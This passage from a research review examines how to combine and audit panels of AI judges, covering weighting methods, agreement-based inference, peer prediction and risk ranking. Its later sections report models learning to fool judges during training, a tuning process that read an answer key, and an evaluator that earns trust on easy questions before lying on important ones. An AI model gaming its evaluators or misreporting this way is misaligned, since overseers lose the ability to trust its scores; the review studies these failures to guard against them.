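A simpler explanation is that the differences between subjects may reflect one overly strict judge rather than expertise that varies by subject. GPT-5.4's macro-F1 on IT was 0.124. A judge that rejected every translation would score about the same if one in seven were bad. If GPT-5.4 approved very few IT translations, its weight of −1.29 depends on a handful of cases. Its weight on media was zero to three decimal places, which is what the regression would produce if GPT-5.4 had given the same verdict on every media translation in the training data.

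The experiment doesn't show whether local weights help, because it didn't test an equally weighted panel or one that used the same weights for all three subjects.

### Why the gains differ

Human labels are part of the explanation. Li and colleagues' predictors could learn from them directly that a judge gives long answers undeserved full marks. SkillAggregation can detect only that the judge departs from the pattern shared by the other judges and GPT-2, and BT-sigma can detect only that the judge's preferences are noisy or contradictory. If most judges overrated long answers, both methods might treat the error as correct. But labels don't guarantee a gain, since LLM Jury-on-Demand had thousands of them for the groundedness of summaries and still lost.

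Part of the difference also comes from how unequal the judges were. Li and colleagues' judges had correlations from 0.06 to 0.63 on RAG groundedness, so simply giving the weakest ones little weight helped a lot. Sun and colleagues' larger judges were all between 77.5% and 80.2% accurate on HaluEval. But fixed weights are enough for a judge that is weak everywhere, and question-level weights help only when the judges' relative strengths change from one text to another.

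Such changes are more likely between tasks than within one, but none of the three systems' tests compared separate weights for each task with a single set shared across very different tasks. Sun and colleagues trained on each dataset separately, and the BT-sigma experiments applied all their criteria to the same texts. Li and colleagues' single-judge results give some idea of what such a comparison might show.

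Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher correlation than GPT-OSS-20B on the groundedness of summaries (0.56 to 0.45), but a lower one on the groundedness of RAG answers (0.56 to 0.62). Even so, one good judge did nearly as well as choosing the best judge for each category. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest correlation, or tied for it, in four of the six categories, and was 0.04 and 0.02 behind the leader in the other two. Using it for everything would have lowered the average correlation by only 0.01 compared with choosing the best judge for each category, and using Claude for everything would have lowered it by 0.03. Local records may help more when the tasks differ more, such as judging summaries and checking proofs.

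The comparison is also more informative when the simpler panel is strong. LLM Jury-on-Demand used measurements of the text that the fixed panels lacked, so its advantage combines better weights with extra information. The two versions of SkillAggregation separate these effects, because both use GPT-2 to process the text but only the question-level version lets the judges' skills vary with it. With small judges on HaluEval, the question-level version beat a majority vote by 4.9 points but beat the task-level version by only 0.23 points.

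## What can be done where there are no correct answers to score evaluators against?

Without correct answers, users can still estimate each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement among the judges, and identify the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Both methods work only if the judges make different mistakes. When most of a panel confidently makes the same mistake, its votes can look exactly like those of a panel that is right. Users then need outside evidence, usually a few human labels, to tell the two apart.

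### Why records are scarcest where oversight is hardest

Establishing ground truth can take a lot of expert time. A mathematician may need days to check a proof that an AI judge marks in seconds. Ground truth can also come too late. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, note that a question about world politics can take several months or longer to resolve. Sometimes people dispute the answer. Kohli used datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item, and concedes that the majority label on the most contested items may be a popular preference rather than a correct answer.

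The hardest case is a question beyond the checkers' ability. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) point out in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that a superhuman model would reason better than its supervisors on most tasks and could exploit their mistakes. Labels from weak checkers also make a judge's measured accuracy misleading. Suppose the checkers are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. A judge that is right on 95%, with independent errors, will agree with them only 77% of the time, while a judge that gives the same answers as the checkers, including their mistakes, will score 100%.

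A local record therefore tends to cover the questions that people found easy to check. AI judges can't fully make up for the missing labels. If a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's biases can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, according to a theorem by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that Kohli cites.

### Inferring the answers and the error rates together

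In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose judges A, B and C answer 100 yes-or-no questions, with "yes" and "no" equally likely to be correct. All three agree on 44 questions. C disagrees with the other two on 30, B on 14 and A on 12. A simplified version of the method, with one accuracy per judge, works as follows.

1. Take the majority verdict as correct. A is then right on 88 questions, B on 86 and C on 70.
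2. Apply the log-odds rule with these accuracies to find the chance that each majority verdict is right. It is 99% when all three agree, 95% when C dissents, 74% when B dissents and 66% when A dissents.
3. Estimate the accuracies again, using these chances as fractions of a correct verdict. Each time A dissents, for example, A earns 0.34 of a correct verdict and B and C earn 0.66 each. The new accuracies are 86%, 84% and 63%.
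4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

After many rounds, the estimates settle at 90%, 80% and 60%. A's verdict now outweighs those of B and C combined, so the method follows A on the 12 questions where A dissents. If the judges' errors are independent, this raises the panel's expected accuracy from 87.6% to 90%.

With three judges, a formula gives the same result directly. Let c be twice the share of questions on which two judges agree, minus 1. If their errors are independent, c for A and B equals (2p_A − 1)(2p_B − 1), where p is a judge's accuracy. It follows that

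(2p_A − 1)² = c_AB × c_AC / c_BC.

A and B agree on 74 questions, A and C on 58, and B and C on 56. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, so p_A is 0.9. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would fit the votes equally well, so users must also assume that most judges do better than chance. The full method, like SkillAggregation, estimates each judge's accuracy separately for each possible correct answer.

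### When a biased majority looks reliable

Shared errors can mislead this method. The more often B and C agree, the larger c_BC is in the formula and the lower A's estimated accuracy. Suppose A is right on 90% of questions, while B and C are each right on 70% and always give the same verdict. A agrees with them 66% of the time. A's estimated accuracy is then 66%, and that of B and C is 100%, so the panel follows B and C and is right on 70% of questions instead of the 90% A would get alone. If B and C agreed on only 90% of questions, their estimated accuracy would still be 95%, against 68% for A.

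A more sophisticated analysis of the same votes wouldn't help, because a panel in which B and C are perfect and A is right 66% of the time would produce exactly the same pattern. A few expert labels would help. On questions where A dissents, A is right 79% of the time in the first case and never in the second, so an expert who checked three of these questions would have a 99% chance of telling the two cases apart.

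*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes measuring each model's skill by its agreement with the panel's majority, and treating low agreement as a sign of a possible outlier. The paper argues that this avoids circularity because the consensus comes from all the models. In the example, though, this method would identify A, the best judge, as the outlier.

Real judges share many errors. In Kohli's main test, on whether one sentence follows from another, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). The judges also shared a bias towards answering "contradiction".

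Kohli converts the average correlation between judges' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes:

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the result is 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46.

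Some of these shared errors may reflect doubtful labels. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

On this test, Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On three other datasets, it scored between 0.1 points below and 0.8 points above the majority vote. Labels would not have helped much either, because weighting judges by their measured accuracy never gained more than 0.2 points.

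Agreement is better evidence of a correct answer on some tasks than on others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models choose among 12 answers written by another model. Their consensus beat both a single AI verifier and the most common answer on seven benchmarks, which the paper attributes to the models making different errors. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling brought no consistent gain on questions whose answers are hard to check, even with 25 times the compute used for a single answer. A plausible reason for the difference is that wrong calculations lead to many different answers, while a common misconception leads many models to the same one.

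### Modelling the links between judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues replace the independence assumption with an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets. Let v_j be 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 if it votes "no". For each correct answer, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(Σ h_j v_j + Σ W_jk v_j v_k),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The value h_j reflects how readily judge j votes "yes". W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote "yes" together and negative if they tend not to. If every W_jk is zero, the judges are independent.

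The paper's three-judge example shows how much this can matter. Judges 1 and 3 give the same verdict on 93% of items, but on one item judge 1 votes "no" while judges 2 and 3 vote "yes". Treating the three votes as independent evidence gives a 96.8% chance that "yes" is correct. But this combination of votes occurs on 0.48% of the items where "no" is correct and only 0.02% of those where "yes" is, so the true chance is 3.8%. The example is artificial, since judges 1 and 3 are usually wrong and the combination appears on only about one item in 400.

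In the simpler version of the model, the links between judges are the same whichever answer is correct, and the result is still a weighted vote. In the fuller version, the links can depend on which answer is correct, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence. If judges tend to vote alike on toxic comments but split on harmless ones, even a unanimous vote of "harmless" could suggest that a comment is toxic.

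The researchers tested both versions with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They estimated the links without labels, alternating between estimating the answers and estimating the judges' behaviour, much as in the Dawid–Skene method. The table shows accuracy on new items.

| | Links depend on the answer | Same links for both answers | Weighted vote assuming independence | Majority vote |
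|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 90% | 88% | 82% | 80% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 79% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| Is a summary correct? | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

Modelling the links between judges gained seven or eight points over the weighted vote, much more than question-level weights gained in SkillAggregation. But the comparison didn't include the best single judge, which matched or beat the whole panel in most of Kohli's tests. The fuller model also needs more data, because with six judges it has 43 quantities to estimate, compared with 13 if the judges are assumed to be independent. The researchers used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items for each task.

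Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for biases that many judges share, such as a preference for long answers. Their method separates direct links between particular judges from broader factors that move many judges' scores together. By default, it treats the strongest of these factors as quality, on the assumption that quality affects the scores more than any shared bias does. The method reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. But if length affected the scores more than quality did, the method could mistake length for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when users doubt the assumption.

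### Scoring people against each other

Peer prediction scores people by how informative their answers are about other people's answers. Its designers wanted a way to reward honest reports when nobody could check them, but the scores can also stand in for a track record. One version, called correlated agreement, compares two people's votes using

Σ |d_uv − d_u d_v|,

where d_uv is how often the first votes u while the second votes v, and d_u and d_v are how often each gives that vote overall. Two judges who each label a random 95% of responses safe score zero, while two who each vote "yes" half the time and agree on 80% of items score 0.6. The score removes agreement due to chance but not agreement due to a shared bias.

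Wang, Liu and Chen (2021) tested five such scores on 14 sets of human forecasts and judgments, including some from forecasting tournaments and others about US state capitals, skin lesions and art prices. For each question, they averaged the answers of the top 10% of participants by peer score, or the top ten if that was more people. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

The table shows results for one of the five scores on some of the datasets. Lower figures are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.5. Like Dawid–Skene, the inference method estimates the answers and people's reliability together.

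| | Simple average | Best peer scores | Inference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, second set | 0.174 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, second set | 0.184 | 0.196 | 0.325 |
| State capitals, third group | 0.347 | 0.114 | 0.000 |
| Skin lesions | 0.441 | 0.429 | 0.610 |
| Art prices, first group | 0.473 | 0.535 | 0.733 |

Averaging the answers of the people with the best peer scores significantly beat the simple average on eight to ten datasets, depending on the score used, and lost on one. The inference method was almost perfect on some datasets but did worse than always answering 50% on four, although the paper's text gives the number as three. Peer scores were therefore the safer substitute for a track record, perhaps because Wang and colleagues used them only to choose whom to include and weighted those people equally.

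The theory behind the scores assumes that people's errors are independent once the correct answer is known, which is doubtful for AI judges. It also assumes that the questions are alike, so that people's answers relate to the truth in the same way on each one. If judges are good at summaries and bad at proofs, mixing the two breaks this second assumption. A user could calculate separate scores for each type, but would then have fewer verdicts for each. In the tournament datasets, a majority of people were right on 86% to 96% of questions, so agreeing with the majority was usually a sign of accuracy.

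Qiu and colleagues adapted peer prediction to written answers from AI models. A separate model, which can be small, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The second participant's reward is the change in the logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. The system adds up these rewards over all pairs of participants.

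Peer prediction works even when the separate model is much weaker than the participants. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of an ordinary AI judge, the judge's scores were worse than random guesses, but peer prediction still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times. In another experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to be deceptive, then retrained it on peer-prediction scores from a model with only 0.135 billion parameters. The retraining restored most of the larger model's lost truthfulness.

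The mathematical guarantee is that no participant can expect to gain by lying, provided everyone shares the same background beliefs and the others report honestly. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for large, diverse groups whose beliefs differ. But a model can honestly report a misconception, and if the other models share it, its answer will help predict theirs.

### Asking people what others will say

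Meta-predictions are forecasts of what other people will forecast. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, give each person a weight proportional to

|own probability − predicted average of others|.

Suppose four people put the chance that a statement is true at 70% and expect the others to average 68%. A fifth says 10% and expects the others to average 65%. The simple average is 58%, but the weighted average is 18%, because the fifth person's answer is much further from the average they expect and so gets 87% of the weight. The idea is that someone who knowingly departs from common opinion probably has extra information. But someone who gave the same answers because they were confident in a false theory would get the same weight.

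The method needs no track record and sets new weights for every question, so in principle it can recognise a specialist on the first question in their field. The theory assumes that people start from the same belief, receive independent private information and know how likely others are to have received each kind.

The researchers tested it on 500 true-or-false school science statements, analysing answers from 459 people who each saw 100 of them. After a standard adjustment that pushed its forecasts towards 0% or 100%, the method scored 6.6 points higher than a simple average on a scale from 0 to 100. It still scored 6.2 points higher when the simple average received the same adjustment, so the weights accounted for most of the gain. The method didn't beat every alternative on the easiest statements, where few people had special knowledge.

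Related methods have done worse with AI judges. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested several rules that favour answers more common than the voters predicted. Four models judged 871 code-review items, and every rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, though the rules made the panel's stated confidence more realistic. The paper notes that the methods' original assumptions fit AI models poorly, because the models share much of their training data and don't respond to rewards as strategic human voters would.

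### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

A user can estimate how risky a verdict is to accept instead of trying to improve it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) presents SCUR, a method that ranks a panel's verdicts by risk without using labels. Each judge gives a probability that answer A is better than answer B. Where possible, the judges also see the answers in the opposite order or follow a different rubric.

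SCUR models the log-odds of each probability as

a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise.

Here q_i is the panel's underlying preference on item i, a_j is how strongly judge j follows it, and b_j is the judge's general leaning towards A. The last two terms measure how condition c, such as reversing the order, affects the whole panel and judge j in particular. SCUR then predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' responses and calculates three signals:

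- **Uncertainty** is high when the average predicted probability is close to 50%.
- **Mismatch** is high when judges differ from what the others' responses predict, or are themselves unsure.
- **Sensitivity** is high when the model expects a change of order or rubric to shift the judges' probabilities a lot.

SCUR converts each signal into a percentile, z, by comparing the item with a reference set, and combines them as

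1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3).

One very high percentile is enough to produce a high SCUR score. On one Chatbot Arena item, all the judges preferred A, but people had preferred B. Uncertainty was only at the 65th percentile and mismatch at the 48th, but sensitivity was higher than on almost every reference item, which raised the score to 0.967. A measure based only on disagreement would have given this item the lowest possible risk.

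The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong on all test items and on the half that each method ranked as safest. Of the two simpler methods, one measures how close the judges' average probability is to 50%, and the other measures how uncertain Dawid–Skene's answer is.

| | All items | Safest half, SCUR | Safest half, average probability | Safest half, Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
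| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 12.2% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% | 20.0% |

SCUR did best on all five benchmarks, but the average probability reduced error nearly four-fifths as much and needs no fitted model. The LLMEval² result is weak evidence because each test had only 40 items.

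SCUR's clearest advantage was in comparing items with identical votes from the judges. Given one wrong and one correct verdict from such items, it assigned the higher risk to the wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 61% for the average probability. Dawid–Skene uses only the votes, so it could do no better than chance on these pairs.

These rankings give users a way to handle questions on which no judge deserves trust. On Chatbot Arena, the panel's error rate was 34.3% overall and 19.5% in the safest half, so it must have been about 49% in the riskier half, barely better than a coin flip. Changing the judges' weights would still produce a verdict on every item. If the user instead escalated the riskier half to someone who was always right, the overall error rate would fall to about 10%, compared with 17% if the user escalated a random half. On MMLU, it would be 3% after escalating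 the riskier half and 11% after escalating a random half.

Chatbot Arena has no perfect checker, because its ground truth is one person's preference and another person might disagree. Some of the panel's apparent errors there may be differences of taste.

### What the votes cannot reveal

SCUR ranks verdicts but doesn't estimate how many are wrong. The half it ranked safest had an error rate of 6.2% on MMLU and 23.8% on LLMBar, and a user without labels couldn't have known which to expect. Users therefore still need some ground-truth labels to decide whether that half is safe enough to accept. Labeling 200 randomly chosen accepted verdicts would measure an error rate of 19.5% to within about 5.5 percentage points.

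The most dangerous errors are those that judges all make confidently and under every condition, because all three of SCUR's signals would then be low. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when judges share biases. Reversing the order of the answers can expose a preference for whichever comes first, but not a preference for long ones. A user who suspects a length bias could pad an answer without improving it and see whether the judges' scores rise, but this approach only works for biases someone has thought to test.

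Users should therefore have experts check a random sample of unanimous, apparently safe verdicts as well as those with the highest risk scores. If experts check only the high-risk verdicts, users learn nothing about errors in the verdicts they accept. If 9.1% of the unanimous, apparently safe verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's test, checking 50 of them gives a 99% chance of finding at least one error.

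## Can a local record be gamed?

Both local and global records can be gamed, but by different parties. Local weights help someone who wants bad work accepted, because there may be only one judge to fool. They make it harder for an evaluator to earn trust on easy questions and then abuse it on important ones. Local records also help developers who publish selectively, by giving them more figures to choose from.

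### Fooling the judge that decides

In the two-judge example, local weights let B decide every proof alone, because B is right on 85% of proofs and A on 55%. If B misses some kind of error, the panel misses it too, even if A catches it. Weighting by global accuracy is no safer, since A then makes every decision alone.

Suppose B misjudges 15% of proofs and A misjudges 45%, and these rates are the same for valid and invalid proofs. If an author discovers a flaw that B never notices, the local rule will accept every proof containing it. The global rule will accept 45% of those proofs, and so will a rule that requires both judges to accept a proof. Requiring both would let through only 7% of ordinary invalid proofs, but it would reject 53% of valid ones.

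Training can exploit such flaws without anyone looking for them, because when a judge's scores serve as the training signal, any wrong answer that the judge accepts becomes more common. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how far this can go. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using rewards from judges that couldn't see the correct answers. Each judge's pass mark was set so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The table shows five of the 12 pairings, with the later acceptance rates taken from training steps 101 to 150.

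| Judge | Model in training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, later | Model's accuracy, before | Model's accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |

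If a third of the answers were correct and the judge in the first row still accepted 80% of those, its accuracy would fall from 83% to 62%, so its log-odds weight should fall from 1.56 to 0.49. A user who relied on the old record would give this judge more than three times the weight it should have.

Wang also trained both models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, which suggests the judges' errors had held it back. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with perfect rewards, so those errors may not explain why it failed to improve under the strongest judge.

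In Wang's results, the old record still had some predictive value. Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less badly afterward, with a rank correlation of −0.69. With only 12 pairings, the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to whether models would learn to exploit it. Their judges compared a model's answers with the correct ones, and the six they measured had balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 93% to 99%. Models still learned to earn rewards with worthless answers in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. In one comparison, models did this in all three runs with a judge that had 97.9% accuracy, but in only one run with a related judge that had 93.3% accuracy.

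What mattered was how often training rewarded each kind of worthless answer. With N answers per training step, the expected number of rewards is

N × p × f,

where p is the share of answers of that kind and f is the share of them that the judge accepts. If a model writes 256 answers per step, 1% are of some worthless kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, the model gets about 1.5 undeserved rewards per step. In all 12 runs, the first kind of answer the model exploited was the one with the highest expected number. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in only six.

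However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the worthless answers in the models' earlier training. Models without this earlier training didn't exploit the judges within 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which flaws a model finds first, but not how often models exploit judges in ordinary training.

The planting may also explain why the two studies' findings differ on the value of the old record. Wang's models mostly learned to write fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, which are common in normal test sets. The worthless answers that Lyu and colleagues studied made up only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model, so a normal test would hardly measure how a judge treats them.

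Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems, where most answers in a group earn a reward anyway, so an undeserved reward changes the model less. A judge's record on hard questions can therefore go out of date while its record on easy ones remains accurate, and a single overall figure would hide the difference.

A second AI judge may not reveal the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, then used them to train other models. Some of those models earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b itself by giving a misleading kind of response. One of them, built on Llama 3.1 8B, also beat a stronger model about 90% of the time in a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The model had therefore learned a trick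 that worked on judges in general, and adding judges to a panel gives little protection against tricks like this.

In an earlier case, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reported that a model's training collapsed after the judge began rewarding answers with no reasoning. But training doesn't always make a judge unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked 25,600 answers per run from a model as it trained, and the average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. That judge had been calibrated to give realistic probabilities, which missed the true accuracy by about seven percentage points on average, compared with 14 for an uncalibrated version.

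### Choosing the judge by changing the text

Panels that set new weights for each text may give authors another way to game the evaluation. LLM Jury-on-Demand picks its judges based partly on the text's length, readability and subject matter, all of which the author controls. In principle, an author could change these to get more lenient judges without improving the text. Li and colleagues did not test this, so the risk is an inference from the design. The system keeps several judges and also uses source documents that the author may not control, which should limit the effect.

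Users can prevent this kind of gaming by classifying each question before it is answered. They then can't use clues such as the answer's length, but they may lose little accuracy, since Li and colleagues' system seldom beat the best fixed weights by much. This defence fails if the system being judged also writes the questions.

### Building a record and spending it

An evaluator has a motive to cheat if it or its owner gains from having more influence, as a company paid for each verdict would. Such an evaluator could judge honestly on easy questions until it had a strong record, then give false verdicts on the questions that matter to it.

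Online sellers have gamed their records for years. *ReputationPro* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a seller who makes 198 honest sales of $1 SIM cards and two bad sales of $700 phones. The seller's rating is 99%, although the bad sales account for 88% of the money. One of the real cases it mentions is a Californian who cheated buyers out of more than $300,000.

Zhang and colleagues propose keeping separate ratings by product category, price range and period, which amounts to a set of local records. A buyer looking at phones would see two sales, both bad. Global records are therefore more vulnerable to this trick than local ones, but shrinkage can restore much of that vulnerability. If k is 16, the two phone sales get only 11% of the weight, and the seller's estimated reliability on phones is still 88%. A local record also can't help if the easy and important questions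 belong to the same type. An evaluator could build its record on routine proofs, then use the trust it earned to mislead people about one valuable proof.

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) studied 819 eBay sellers and found that those who left the site received negative feedback at a higher rate just before leaving than over their whole careers. This is consistent with sellers building a reputation and then exploiting it. In a summary for NYU Stern, they add that an outside event might instead have made a seller's service worse and then driven the seller out. Between 22% and 38% of sellers, depending on the product, had first built up a record as buyers, but the evidence that they did so for profit was weak.

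An AI judge can behave like a dishonest seller without changing over time if it can recognise which questions count towards its record. Developers can also give a judge a fresh start by releasing it under a new name. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) lists a similar problem with sellers who rejoin a market under a new identity.

### When scoring rewards false confidence

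Scoring can also give honest evaluators a reason to misreport. Suppose two forecasters both think an event is 60% likely, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both report 60%, they tie. If one reports 70% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* showed that someone who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) notes that the usual contest, in which the highest total score wins, therefore does not reward honesty. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) proposes two contest designs that restore the incentive to report honestly. One is more likely to pick the most accurate forecaster than any other, and the other becomes almost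 certain to pick the most accurate forecaster as the number of events grows.

The same problem arises when the prize is weight in a panel, and its size depends on the score. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, consider weights that fall in proportion to the absolute error. For an expert who believes an event has probability b and reports p, the expected error is

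b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + p(1 − 2b).

This is a straight line in p, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. If one expert believes 49% and another 100%, their average belief is 74.5%. But the first expert will report 0%, so the average report is 50%.

Squared error removes this incentive for experts who care only about their own score, but a weaker one remains for experts who care about their share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an expert who believes 50% while everyone else reports 0%. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so a good score raises the expert's share more than it would otherwise. With three experts and a learning rate of one third, the expert's best report is about 52.5%, which raises their expected share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point compared with reporting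 50%. This effect is therefore a much smaller concern than the use of absolute error.

Freeman and colleagues also give an update rule that removes the remaining incentive:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)),

where loss is the squared error and η is the learning rate. On data from a public forecasting contest, it predicted almost as well as a standard rule. The guarantee covers only experts who care about their weight on the next question, so it doesn't rule out sacrificing some weight now to gain more later. Panels that keep several judges at once need their own rules. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, show that simply adapting the methods for choosing one expert is neither efficient nor effective.

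Budescu and Chen's contribution-weighted model may offer some protection, because it gives no weight to anyone whose past forecasts failed to improve the crowd's. Chen and colleagues report that the model still performed strongly when they added hypothetical malevolent forecasters to data from a real tournament. In *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues describe 50 simulations with dishonest forecasters and also conclude that the model is robust. But the weights are based on past events, so a forecaster who helps the crowd for a year and then lies about one important event would still have full weight for that event.

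### Developers who choose what to report

A developer can mislead users without publishing any false figures. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time with each of five prompts. If the developer tests each prompt on 50 questions and reports only the best result, the judge will appear to be right about 87% of the time, assuming its errors under different prompts are independent. Developers can select among question types in the same way, and they can redraw the boundaries between types after seeing the results.

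Honest tuning can create a similar gap. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt was adjusted on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If the 54 included the original 15 and each directory counted once, agreement on the other 39 was 41%.

Test questions that leak into a judge's training data distort its local records more than its global one. Suppose a public test has 1,000 questions, including 50 proofs, and a judge is right on 55% of the proofs. If it memorised all 50 answers, its measured accuracy on proofs would rise to 100%, but its global accuracy would rise by only about two points. Leaked answers can be hard to spot from the score alone. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automated process for improving AI agents found ways to read the answer key. The affected runs all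 had reported scores of 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

With a global record, developers can also choose the mix of questions. A developer could raise judge A's global accuracy simply by testing it on more summaries. Users can avoid most of these problems by testing judges on their own private questions and settling the question types beforehand, but they have to pay for the labels.

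### Equal weights and weight caps

Equal weights make it harder to win by fooling a single judge, but they waste the best judge's skill. For example, a panel of five might have one specialist that is right on 95% of proofs and four other judges that are each right on 65%, with independent errors. Under log-odds weighting, the specialist has a weight of 2.94 and the other four have a combined weight of 2.48, so the specialist always decides. A cap could instead let the specialist count as much as three of the other judges, so the four could overrule it only if they all agreed. The table compares accuracy on ordinary proofs with accuracy on proofs that are certain to fool the specialist but are no harder for the others.

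| | Ordinary proofs | Proofs that fool the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights | 95.0% | 0% |
| Specialist counts as three judges | 94.5% | 17.9% |
| Equal weights | 85.8% | 56.3% |

The cap loses half a percentage point on ordinary proofs, so it helps overall once about 3% of proofs fool the specialist. Equal weights do better than the cap only when that share exceeds about 18%. If the same trick fools several judges at once, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, both defences help less than estimated here.

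A developer can also game equal weights by adding judges. Entering four slightly different copies of one judge into a panel with three others gives the developer four of the seven votes. Capping each judge's weight doesn't prevent this, so users need to cap the combined weight of all judges from one developer or model family.

If judges or their developers compete for influence, a cap also reduces the reward for improving. *Incentive Problems with Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020) describes the same dilemma with prizes. Overly flat payouts give people little reason to work on their forecasts, while payouts that favour the top few bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

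### Using the lower end of the interval

A user can weight a judge by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy, rather than by the measured accuracy itself. Under Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the interval, a judge with 18 correct verdicts out of 20 counts as 70% accurate, and one with 180 out of 200 counts as 85%. This makes it harder to benefit from a short, lucky or selectively reported record, but it also puts new specialists at a disadvantage. The judge with 18 out of 20 would get less weight than one with 160 out of 200, which counts as 74%, even though the first may well be the better judge.

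The method does not protect against a long record of easy questions. The seller with 198 good sales out of 200 would still count as 96% reliable.

### Hidden audits and fresh questions

In a random audit, experts check a small share of verdicts, and neither the judge nor the system being judged can tell in advance which ones. If experts check 5% of verdicts, or 500 out of 10,000, they have a 90% chance of catching at least one false verdict from a judge that gives 45, but only a 5% chance of catching a judge that gives just one. Users should therefore check a larger share of the verdicts on important questions, or all of them if there are few.

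Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, tested a stricter version of this idea on robot-arm and driving models that train on their own experience. In each round, the training process's own judge and a "sealed" judge both scored the new model. The sealed judge used a simulator's exact scoring rules on conditions hidden from the training process. In one round, the robot arm's own judge accepted 65 of 196 failures as successes. The researchers tried five ready-made AI judges on the same failures, and three accepted more. The largest accepted the fewest failures but recognised only 69% of real successes.

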